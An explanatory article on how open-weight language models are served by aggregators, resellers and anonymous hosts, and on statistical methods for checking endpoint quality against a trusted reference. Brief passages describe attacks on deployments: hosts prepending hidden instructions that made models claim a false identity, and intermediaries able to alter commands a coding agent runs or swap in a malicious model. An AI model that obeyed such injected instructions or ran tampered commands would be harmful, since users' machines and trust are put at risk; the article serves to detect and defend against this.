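# Open-weight models served by anonymous providers: output quality, tampering and how both are measured

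## Who runs open-weight models for others, and what the user cannot see

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The larger models need several data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which few users own, so companies and individuals run the models on their own hardware and sell access over the internet. These sellers are called providers, and a provider's access point for one model is called an endpoint. Because the weights cost nothing to copy, dozens of providers can sell access under the same model name.

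The same model name can get a buyer different results from different providers. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, describes running a messaging assistant that has handled more than 18 million messages, about a third of them on open models. A request for DeepSeek V4 Flash goes to one of about 20 companies, most of them unfamiliar, and Moustafa calls their endpoints "the same model on paper, but very different models in real life". A buyer therefore has to find out whether an endpoint runs the named model and runs it well, and whether anyone along the way reads or alters the traffic.

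### One request, hop by hop

A programmer's coding agent, which lets a model edit files and run commands, might request a DeepSeek model through an aggregator. Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass requests to many providers through a single interface.

The agent puts the conversation, the relevant files, some settings and the model's name into a request and sends it to the aggregator over an encrypted connection. The aggregator decrypts the request because it has to read it to route it, then sends it to a provider over a second encrypted connection. The provider's server decrypts the request again, puts it into the format the model expects and passes it to a machine with GPUs. That machine may belong to another party, such as a cloud company or someone renting out spare hardware, and whoever controls it can usually access its memory. The answer returns by the same route. The aggregator and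 the provider can both read and change the text in both directions, and either could have written the model name that appears in the reply.

An untrusted endpoint poses a greater risk with a coding agent than with a chat window, where the risk is to the conversation. Gold (2026) points out in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* that the agent executes commands from the model's reply on the user's computer, so whoever runs the endpoint can choose what code runs there. The operator can also choose the code according to the requester's country or organisation, in which case a tester somewhere else would see nothing wrong.

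The user often does not choose the provider either. According to OpenRouter's *provider routing* guide, the service by default sets aside providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds, then picks among the cheapest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider charging $1 per million tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write) is therefore nine times as likely to come first as one charging $3. If the first choice fails, OpenRouter automatically tries another provider. Two requests sent a second apart can therefore go to different companies. Users can name a provider and turn off the fallback. Anyone testing a particular provider has to do both first, or the results will mix output from different providers.

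A reseller forwards requests to someone else's model service. This adds at least one more hop, and the reseller normally does not disclose where the requests go. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied 17 such services and found that 11 ran on open-source relay software. The software allows a reseller's customers to resell the access they bought, a feature called secondary redistribution. The user does not know how many hops there are.

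### Degrees of anonymity

A provider is anonymous if the user cannot establish who runs it, what equipment it uses or who is legally accountable for it. Few providers are completely anonymous or completely open, and the degree of anonymity matters a good deal.

The most accountable providers are companies with a known name and address, such as DeepSeek, which sells access to its own model, and Cloudflare and Alibaba, which host it. A customer cannot see their machines but knows whom to complain to.

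The next group is little-known providers that users reach through an aggregator. OpenRouter lists more than 80 providers, and applicants go through a written application, a technical review, a call and a security questionnaire. So even when the user has never heard of a provider, the aggregator has spoken to it and can remove it. But according to OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* guide, hosts fill in their own model listings, including the field for numerical precision, and OpenRouter offers only its "best knowledge" of hosts' prompt-logging policies.

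This is the one part of the market with good traffic figures. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used archived pages to reconstruct OpenRouter's volume. In February 2024 the service handled about 12 billion tokens a week, and by October 2026 its weekly volume had reached 164 trillion. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post last updated in August, put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that went to named models. If that share held into October, open-weight traffic was roughly 100 trillion tokens a week. That total combines well-known and obscure providers, and it leaves out large enterprises that buy through negotiated contracts instead.

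Less is known about storefront resellers. The 17 services in the study by Zhang and colleagues sold access mostly to closed models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers do not sell. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. One had a valid corporate registration, and four have since shut down. Nobody has published their traffic, but the researchers found them through academic projects, which gives some idea of their reach. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that called a language model over the internet, 21 used at least one of these services, and a wider search found 187 papers that did. The sample covers only academics who publish their code, so it is little guide to commercial use.

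In a compute market, GPU owners, often identified only by an account name, rent out their hardware through a shared platform. Two hosts on Moustafa's list, AkashML and Io Net, are offshoots of such markets. The user sees the platform's brand and cannot learn whose machine produced the response. There seems to be no public traffic figure for this tier.

Some servers are open to the public even though nobody meant to offer them. Ollama, a popular free program for running models at home or in an office, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet with no login. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most came and went. Of all the hosts, 36% appeared exactly once, while about 23,000 accounted for three quarters of all observations.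 The researchers could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

Later counts differ widely because they cover different things. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). A one-day scan will always find fewer servers than a running total, but that may not explain the whole gap with the earlier project, whose persistent core was three times as large. Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September, 2% of which required a login (cited in Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). The largest published count, from Censys, is 267,915 servers in July 2026, up from 164,088 the previous October (cited in Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release*). It includes AI-related software of every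 kind, and a single workflow tool accounts for 113,926 of the servers, so it is a poor guide to how many models are open to strangers.

These scans also don't show how much strangers use such machines. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) gives some indication. Lenhard's fraud-detection company put 14 decoy model servers online and logged 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything, while most were cataloguing what was available.

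The tiers also overlap. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud, so even the last server a user can trace may be forwarding requests. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, mrdecentralize describes a storefront that resold unauthorized access, including access to exposed servers, at discounts of 40 to 60% for about 40 days around the turn of 2026. Its customers could not identify the reseller, and the machine that answered them could belong to a victim who did not know it was being used.

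### What a host controls besides the weights

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the host's software draws one. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.8 has a log probability of about −0.22. Temperature $T$ controls how often less likely tokens are drawn, by turning each probability $p_i$ into $p_i^{1/T}/\sum_j p_j^{1/T}$. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Two hosts with identical weights and different temperatures will produce noticeably different text.

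Temperature is only one of the settings in the host's hands. The others include:

- Precision. Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and cost. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Of 27 DeepSeek V4 Flash hosts that Moustafa charted, ten declared no precision at all, DeepSeek itself among them. On the exposed Ollama servers, 4-bit formats made up 72% of what SentinelLABS saw.
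- The prompt template, which turns a conversation into the single marked-up string the model learned to read in training. A slightly wrong template still yields fluent answers, only worse ones.
- The tool-call parser. When a model wants to run a search or a command, it writes the call as text, and the host's parser has to recognise it. When the parser misses, the user gets a line of raw markup as the reply.
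- Length limits, on both the input and the answer. A host that cuts a long document short gives the model less to work from.
- Which settings to honour. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a host that does not support all of its settings, and the host ignores the ones it does not know. When Moustafa sent one prompt to some two dozen hosts at low, high and maximum reasoning effort, most responded to the setting, but four stood out as exceptions.
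- Hidden instructions. A host can put its own text ahead of the user's. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in this way that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models then mostly gave the false identity when asked. Asking an endpoint what it is proves very little.

The host also decides how much evidence to return. Log probabilities make checking much easier, but three of the eight open-model providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not return them.

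### Mistake, cost-cutting and malice

A provider can return bad output by mistake. Moustafa sent three tiny test images through every host of two open vision models. On one of the models, Together and Venice returned a success status code but replied that there was no image. The most likely explanation is a misconfigured server. Comparing hosts helps distinguish provider faults from model faults. Every host of the same model, including the developer's own, got the colours wrong, so that fault lay in the model.

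A provider may substitute a smaller model to cut costs. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sells Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but runs the 70-billion version, which needs roughly a sixth of the memory and computation. The closest thing to a documented case comes from resellers. Zhang and colleagues found endpoints sold under one model's name whose answers matched the fingerprint of another. They note that such a match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that it does not establish intent. A provider may also reroute requests to a different model when the right one is overloaded, in which case the customer still does not get the model they were billed for.

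Someone may also tamper with the model maliciously. Some visitors to Lenhard's decoy servers tried to replace the model. Had the servers been real, a successful attacker could have altered the commands that reached developers' machines, and neither the owner nor the users would have known.

The same symptom can have any of these causes. Suppose a coding agent receives an instruction to install a software package with a slightly wrong name. A truncated prompt could produce that error, and so could a smaller substitute model that makes up names more often. An intermediary who has registered a malicious package under that name could also have inserted the instruction. The missing images are ambiguous too, since skipping an image saves computation. Testing outputs can show that an endpoint differs from the claimed model, but finding out why takes other evidence, such as whether the fault goes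 away when someone reports it or appears only for certain users.

The market gives providers a reason to lower quality, because they know exactly what they are running while the buyer pays for a model's name and cannot check what is behind it. Open-weight models also sell at low prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts them at about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, a 2025 estimate, but only 15% of the dollars, so they earn roughly a fifth as much per token as closed models. Under the default routing rule, a provider that halves its price quadruples its weight in the random selection, and the documented formula does not include answer quality. Concern for reputation can discourage cheating. Gold trusts the big American labs not to be malicious because of their self-interest and the US courts, and says explicitly that their ethics are not a reason. An anonymous provider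 has much less to lose, both in reputation and in court.

### False positives, p-values and power

Most tests assume that a provider is honest, meaning that its answers follow the same probabilities as the claimed model's, and then look for evidence against that. A false positive occurs when a test flags an honest provider. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the provider is honest. People often misread it as the probability that the provider is honest. Testers commonly flag a provider when the p-value falls below 0.05, which means accepting a false positive in one out of twenty tests of honest providers. Statistical power is the probability that a test catches a real deviation of a given size. It rises with the number of queries and falls as the deviation gets subtler.

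Testing many providers makes false accusations likely. If 20 honest hosts of one model are each tested at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of accusing at least one of them is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. If 10 of 100 endpoints cheat, a test with a power of 0.8 at the same threshold flags on average 8 of the cheats and 4.5 of the 90 honest endpoints, so more than a third of the accusations are wrong.

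## Setting up a trusted reference and measuring normal variation

Even an honest host's answers rarely match a trusted copy's word for word. A tester therefore needs to run a trusted copy of the claimed model, called a reference deployment, and measure how often its answers to the same prompt differ between runs. This is the normal variation, and only differences beyond it count against a provider.

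### Choosing the reference

One option is to download the weights and run them on owned or rented hardware. The tester then knows the exact weights, precision and prompt template, can read log probabilities, and can change one setting at a time. The main obstacle is the hardware's cost.

A self-hosted copy can also be wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. It answered 17.7% of benchmark questions correctly, while the 16-bit version answered 57.2% correctly. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same 4-bit weights in another program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey in which changing only the serving program moved one model's score on the school maths benchmark GSM8K by up to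 16.6 percentage points. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one user debugged a self-hosted Kimi K2 to make it call tools as reliably as it does on the service run by its developer, Moonshot AI.

The other option is the developer's own service, which needs no hardware and presumably runs the model as the developer intended. Some developers also publish target scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists results from the company's own service and the settings used, such as 98.4 on the AIME 2025 maths competition at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 98,304 tokens. But customers can't see what the developer runs, and the developer can change it without notice. The developer also competes with the hosts under test.

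A self-hosted copy of the model is a better reference than the developer's service if the tester can afford one and it first reproduces the developer's published scores. A tester who relies on the developer's service should rerun the reference alongside every test, because the developer may have changed the setup since the last run.

### Fixing the provider and the settings

On an aggregator, the tester first has to make sure that every request reaches the same endpoint. By default, OpenRouter chooses hosts based on price, recent speed, rate limits, failures and well-formed tool calls, according to its current guide. The mix of hosts can therefore change between runs on different days, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

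To pin a provider, the tester turns off fallback by setting `allow_fallbacks` to false and names the exact endpoint. The company's name alone can match more than one, as with DeepInfra, which offers Gemma 4 31B through both an 8-bit endpoint and a "turbo" endpoint. Setting `require_parameters` to true excludes hosts that would ignore some of the request's settings. The chosen company can still change its own setup or forward the request elsewhere.

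The tester then matches everything else:

- The prompt, down to the whitespace.
- The template. On a chat endpoint the host applies it, so the tester puts the developer's published template on the reference and treats any deviation as the host's.
- The reasoning mode and effort level.
- The sampling settings. Temperature 0 is the usual choice because it removes deliberate randomness, but according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, some reasoning models refuse it. Those models need the developer's recommended temperature and many repeats, or a test that compares whole distributions of answers.
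- The length limit on answers.

Hosts may accept a setting without applying it properly. Kimi K2's developer fixes several sampling settings, and EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* is a quick test that sends forbidden values and checks that the host rejects them.

The tester's own settings can make a good host look terrible. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and changed only the maximum length of an answer:

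| Limit (tokens) | Answers that hit the limit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model solved one problem out of 1,319 because it was cut off before reaching an answer. Reasoning models need a much higher limit. With thinking switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Raising the limit until almost no answer hits it fixes this. If answers from one host still stop well below the requested limit, the host is probably imposing its own.

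Scoring can similarly distort results. Verma scored the same set of answers using three rules for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

The log should hold the exact request, the raw reply, the time, the reason the answer stopped, token counts, errors, and the model and provider names returned. For a self-hosted reference, it should also record the model revision, software versions, GPU type and number, precision and cache settings. Raw replies matter most when something goes wrong. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested gpt-oss-20b on chemistry questions that required tools. The model scored 52% when they counted only final answers. They found in the logs that the endpoint's parser had often returned the model's tool calls as plain text. The model scored 97% on the runs that the endpoint handled correctly.

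### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt often gives different answers. This happens because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A language model does billions of additions for each token.

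The order of addition changes with how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together as a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main cause of varying results, rather than the common explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The server is consistent for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests are in it.

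Rounding errors are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, an error can reverse their order, and the rest of the output then follows from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several GPU types and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common full answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

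The company then replaced the kernels with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 answers instead of 26. A tester can run a reference this way, but other hosts' outputs will still differ from it because they use different GPUs and software.

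Those differences change the wording much more than the results. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B with nothing changed, under 1% of the texts differed. Switching to another implementation of attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, changed 39% to 55% of texts across three models. Reusing stored computation for repeated prompt openings changed 34% to 47% of texts in another three-model test, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Testers should therefore compare scored answers, because comparing raw text would wrongly flag almost every honest host.

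### How often scored answers change

Kübler and colleagues measured this on 25,282 benchmark questions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, changed one thing at a time, and counted the questions whose score flipped from right to wrong or back:

| Change | Scores that flipped | Correct (baseline 42.43%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 1.3% | 42.45% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | 42.45% |
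| Older GPU type | 2.7% | 42.58% |
| Different serving program | 2.8% | 42.51% |
| 8-bit model | 8.7% | 42.48% |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 41.65% |
| 4-bit model | 12.6% | 40.70% |

The 8-bit model flipped far more scores than any rerun did, yet it was no worse overall. A high flip rate is therefore evidence of a different setup, not necessarily a worse one.

Two 2026 experiments on hosted endpoints seem to disagree about how much variation between reruns matters. Adeniji and colleagues concluded that setting the temperature to 0 does not make results reproducible on shared endpoints. They ran 948 maths problems twice on an institution's shared service, with models that worked step by step using a calculator. Mistral Large 3 was either right both times or wrong both times on 511 of 516 problems. gpt-oss-20b was consistent in this way on only 398 of 432, so about 8% of its results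 changed between right and wrong.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* that extra reruns add little. They sent each of 150 requests ten times to two Llama models hosted by Groq and to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, asking for function calls in a fixed format. Across the ten runs, the results changed for only 1, 3 and 4 of the 150 requests on the three models.

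The gap most likely comes from output length. A multi-step solution is much longer than a function call, so near-ties between tokens are more likely to occur and affect later steps. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing between runs, a 50-token call would diverge 0.5% of the time and a 2,000-token solution 18%, although many divergences don't change the answer. The shared service can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral was 99% stable on it. But the experiments also differed in model, host and scoring, and neither experiment isolated the cause. A tester should run a small pilot on the actual task before deciding how many reruns to pay for.

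Chen and colleagues also report that harmless rewording of prompts moved results 11 to 58 times more than reruns did. This looks overstated, because the ratio divides a spread across individual questions by a spread across whole-benchmark averages. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread per question. By that measure, rewording moved results roughly four times as much as reruns for the smaller Llama, 1.7 times as much for Gemini and no more than reruns for the larger Llama. Identical prompts are still worth using, since they take no extra effort.

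All these figures come from researchers' machines, an institutional service and named companies. An anonymous provider may spread requests over more varied hardware, so the tester should send it the same questions twice, as with the reference. If the provider's two sets of answers differ much more than the reference's do, a single comparison between them is weak evidence about the provider.

### Comparing the reference with itself

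Moonshot AI has measured normal variation in its own service. According to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, repeated runs averaged 76%, with a low of 75.81%, on a measure of how closely decisions to call a tool match those in a reference run. The company set 73% as the minimum for other hosts. Without the self-comparison, a host scoring 75% would appear to get a quarter of its decisions wrong. The three-point allowance seems to be a judgement call, and Moonshot gives no false-positive rate for it.

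A tester can instead calculate how surprising a result is. Suppose the reference answers 500 questions twice and disagrees with itself on 20, or 4%. A provider answers the same questions and disagrees with the reference's first run on 45, or 9%. The excess is 5 percentage points. If the two counts are independent, its standard error, the typical size of chance fluctuations in that difference, is

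$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times 0.96}{500}+\frac{0.09\times 0.91}{500}}\approx 0.0155$$

or 1.55 points. The excess is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. If the provider's true rate of disagreement were the same as the reference's, an excess this large would turn up about once in 1,500 tests. That is strong enough to survive testing 20 hosts, for which a cautious tester would divide the 0.05 threshold by 20.

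The counts are not independent, because both comparisons use the same questions and the same first run. A question on which the model gives two answers almost equal probability is likely to flip in both. McNemar's test corrects for this by ignoring questions that behave the same way in both comparisons. If 12 questions flipped both times, that leaves 8 that flipped only for the reference and 33 only for the provider. The result is $(33-8)/\sqrt{33+8}$, or 3.9 standard errors, so the simple calculation understated the evidence in this case.

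A bigger problem is that the 20 may have come from rerunning the reference on the same machine. In Kübler and colleagues' data, a harmless change of GPU or software flipped about twice as many scores as an identical rerun. If so, and if that ratio held, an honest host with other hardware would disagree with the reference on roughly 42 questions, and 45 would be unremarkable. The baseline should therefore include runs on different GPUs and serving programs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking answers by recomputing them while tolerating rounding noise, recommends pooling all setups that the tester would accept. Pooling can make the test less sensitive, though. With two GPU types in the pool, a small change in temperature was harder to detect on one of the two models they tested.

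Even a real excess of disagreements doesn't mean the answers are worse, as was the case with the 8-bit Llama. Kübler and colleagues test for harm by looking at the direction of the flips. If the provider is different but no worse, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips should be about equally common. Suppose all 45 disagreements in the example are flips of one kind or the other. A split of 24 right-to-wrong and 21 wrong-to-right would be no evidence of harm, while a split of 30 to 15 would have a p-value of about 0.02.

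## Comparing benchmark scores across providers of the same model

The most common check on a provider is to run the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, on every endpoint that serves the same model. OpenRouter does this continuously for its hosts and publishes the scores. Moustafa recorded the scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026, when each was a rolling 32-day average. DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 81.3% on TAU-Bench Airline, a test of tool use.

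Most of the other 31 hosts with both scores were a few points lower. On the science test, 27 of them scored between 84% and 90%, and the other four between 70% and 76%. On tool use, 29 scored between 70% and 78%, Nebius scored 65.3% and DigitalOcean 58.4%. The same day's scores for another model, GLM 5.3 Flash from the developer Z.ai, put several of these hosts in a very different order:

| Host | DeepSeek V4 Flash: GPQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash: TAU | GLM 5.3 Flash: GPQA | GLM 5.3 Flash: TAU |
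|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | 90.2 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 73.2 |
| NovitaAI | 89.3 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 77.9 |
| Wafer | 84.1 | 76.0 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.3 |
| Sail Research | 70.8 | 75.2 | 50.7 | no score |

DigitalOcean had the worst tool-use score on one model and matched the developer's score on the other. A provider's score on one model is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, so buyers should look up results for the exact model and provider they plan to use.

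### What the two tests measure

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* describes the benchmark as a cheap way to check whether a deployment is working properly. If a model that normally answers these questions correctly suddenly stops doing so, the endpoint is probably broken.

In TAU-Bench Airline, the model plays an airline's support agent, with a policy manual and tools for searching flights, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Another language model plays the customer. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, which covers the version now in use, a program checks whether the final booking database matches the correct one and whether the agent's messages contain certain required text. The agent gets credit only if it passes both checks. In one run, GPT-4o mini downgraded five reservations correctly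 but scored zero because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553.

Some tasks involve a request that the policy forbids, so an agent that does nothing passes them. An endpoint whose tool calls all failed would still get credit for those tasks, so the fault behind a score of 58% can be more serious than it appears.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two hosts each answer $n$ questions once and get fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ right. If the results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

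$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

When two hosts score 90.2% and 75.3% on one run of the 198 GPQA questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The 14.9-point gap is 4 standard errors, far too large to be chance. When they score 90.2% and 87.2%, the 3-point gap is smaller than its standard error of 3.2 points, so one run isn't enough to tell the hosts apart.

To detect a real difference between 90% and 87% with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, each host has to answer

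$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times0.10+0.87\times0.13)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}770$$

questions, or about nine runs of GPQA. A drop from 90% to 75% takes only 97. Comparing 31 hosts with the developer, and dividing the threshold by 31 to limit false accusations, raises the 1,770 to about 3,600.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because hosts tend to miss the same hard questions, which McNemar's test takes into account. If two hosts' results were independent, with scores of 90% and 87%, exactly one host would be right on 20.4% of questions. If that happens on only 8%, about 690 questions are enough to detect the difference. OpenRouter's data suggest that the formula assuming independence overstates the noise. For models that score 88% to 91% on GPQA, the standard deviation between runs is mostly about one point or less, while the formula predicts 2.1 points for a single pass.

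The tool-use scores are noisier. OpenRouter requires at least 45 graded tasks for each combination of model and provider. With 45 tasks, a host with a true pass rate of 75% will score between 62% and 88% in 95% of cases. A single host's shortfall of five or six points could therefore be luck. But DeepSeek beat all 31 other hosts, which would happen only one time in 32 on a given test if every host were equally good, so the typical shortfall on tool use is probably real.

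Averaging over a long period also hides recent changes. If a host's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for the last three days of a 32-day window, its average drops by less than two points. OpenRouter's public leaderboards pool 90 days of runs, so they reflect changes even more slowly. A buyer who suspects a new fault needs to see the latest runs separately.

### Scores against a self-hosted copy

Even a real shortfall against the developer doesn't prove that a host is running the published weights badly, because the developer may be running something better. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, avoids this problem by hosting its own copy of each model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives equal weight to three tests:

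- 500 function-calling tasks, run three times
- 250 hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run ten times
- 25 questions about sets of documents totalling around 100,000 tokens, run 25 times

Artificial Analysis gives each endpoint's score as a percentage of the self-hosted copy's score. It calls a difference significant only if the 95% confidence interval excludes 100%. When it launched the index in August, it reported that most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the self-hosted copy and that DeepSeek's own service scored slightly higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the same is true of V4 Flash, some of the hosts that score a few points below DeepSeek may be running the published weights correctly.

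On three later Artificial Analysis boards, most hosts also scored close together, but five of the 51 endpoints were far behind. *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 hosts of an OpenAI open-weight model. Thirteen scored 90% to 104% of the reference, Together AI scored 81% and Google Vertex scored 78%. In *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 22 of the 25 endpoints with a score reached 95% to 99%, and the other three got 77%, 73% and 67%. In *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, all 11 hosts scored between 95% and 101%.

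Paying more does not reliably avoid low scores. The most expensive GLM-5.3 endpoint, at $34.52 per task, scored 67%, while the cheapest, at $0.45, scored 96%.

Artificial Analysis calculates its confidence intervals from variation between repeats, so they look more reassuring than they should. Asking 25 questions 25 times gives 625 answers, which measure precisely how a host does on those questions but show much less about how it does on other long documents. The composite score can also hide a weakness. A host at 70% of the reference on function calling and 100% on the other two tests averages 90%, just enough to appear on the company's cost and speed chart, which includes only sufficiently accurate endpoints. For someone building an agent, the function-calling score is worth checking separately.

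### Developers' own verifiers

Some developers publish tests for the hosts of their models. Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier, which concentrates on tool calls, sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the host's decisions and tool calls with those of Moonshot AI's own service.

The verifier reports two main numbers. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format, so the remainder are malformed. Trigger similarity, for which Moonshot set its 73% minimum, is a statistic called F1:

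$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{calls made by both}}{\text{calls by the host}+\text{calls by the reference}}$$

If the reference calls a tool on 500 prompts and the host on 450, with 400 prompts in common, F1 is 800/950, or 84%.

A host can format every tool call correctly and still behave differently from the developer's own service. When Moonshot AI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, its own service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703, all in the right format. Fireworks called tools 13% less often, so an agent using its endpoint would more often answer without looking something up.

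A high rate of malformed calls isn't necessarily the host's fault, because weaker models write more of them. In the function-calling test by Chen and colleagues, malformed output made up 30% of the failures for the smaller of the two Llama models on Groq and 7% for the larger one. The rate is therefore informative only when compared with the same model's rate on a trusted deployment. For the same reason, an unexplained rise in malformed calls can be a sign that the host has switched to a smaller model.

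Moonshot AI's newer Kimi Vendor Verifier adds tests for other faults. It first checks that the host enforces the required settings, then runs a five-minute test of reading text in images. Further tests cover image processing, long maths answers, tool calls and programming. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it suits a host preparing a launch better than a customer choosing between 20 endpoints.

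### Finding the cause of a low score

The cheapest place to start is the log of the benchmark run, since several common faults leave traces there.

Truncation is the first cause to check, because the log records which answers hit a length limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis found that the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less. The tester can then compare the host with the reference on only the questions whose answers stopped normally. If the gap disappears, the limit caused it. Detecting input truncation requires a separate test, in which the tester puts a made-up fact at the start of a document, asks for it at the end, and lengthens the document until the host no longer returns it.

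Reduced reasoning also shortens the output, but those answers end normally. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints generally wrote about half as many tokens as the reference. A tester can check for reduced reasoning by repeating Moustafa's test of the reasoning-effort setting and comparing the reasoning token counts. Four hosts, DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice, did not respond as expected in that test. That might explain DigitalOcean's low scores, but GMICloud scored 89.0% on GPQA with the same symptom, so more evidence is needed before treating it as the full explanation. A tester could rerun the reference at lower effort and see whether its score drops to the host's.

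A parser fault shows up as tool-call markup inside an ordinary text reply. Function-calling scores differed a lot between hosts of gpt-oss-120b, and some hosts scored 22% when the reference scored 37%. The tester can extract the calls from the raw text with the reference's parser and score them again. If the score recovers, the host was failing to parse valid calls from the model. Reasoning models have a related failure, in which the whole answer is put in the reasoning field and the reply is empty. Moustafa describes one such reply that used 345 tokens and returned a success code.

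The prompt template is harder to check because the tester can't see the host apply it. Some hosts also offer a plain completion endpoint, which takes text without adding a template. The tester can apply the developer's template, send the result to that endpoint, and see whether the score improves. If the host has no such endpoint, the tester can compare its input token counts with the reference's. If the same short message uses 40 more tokens than on the reference every time, the host is adding something to it, which could be a different template or hidden instructions.

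Models that accept images need a separate test of image input. In Moustafa's image test, DeepInfra's endpoint for Qwen3.5 122B misread the letter K and described solid red as blue. The model's other four hosts made no errors, which rules out the weights as the cause.

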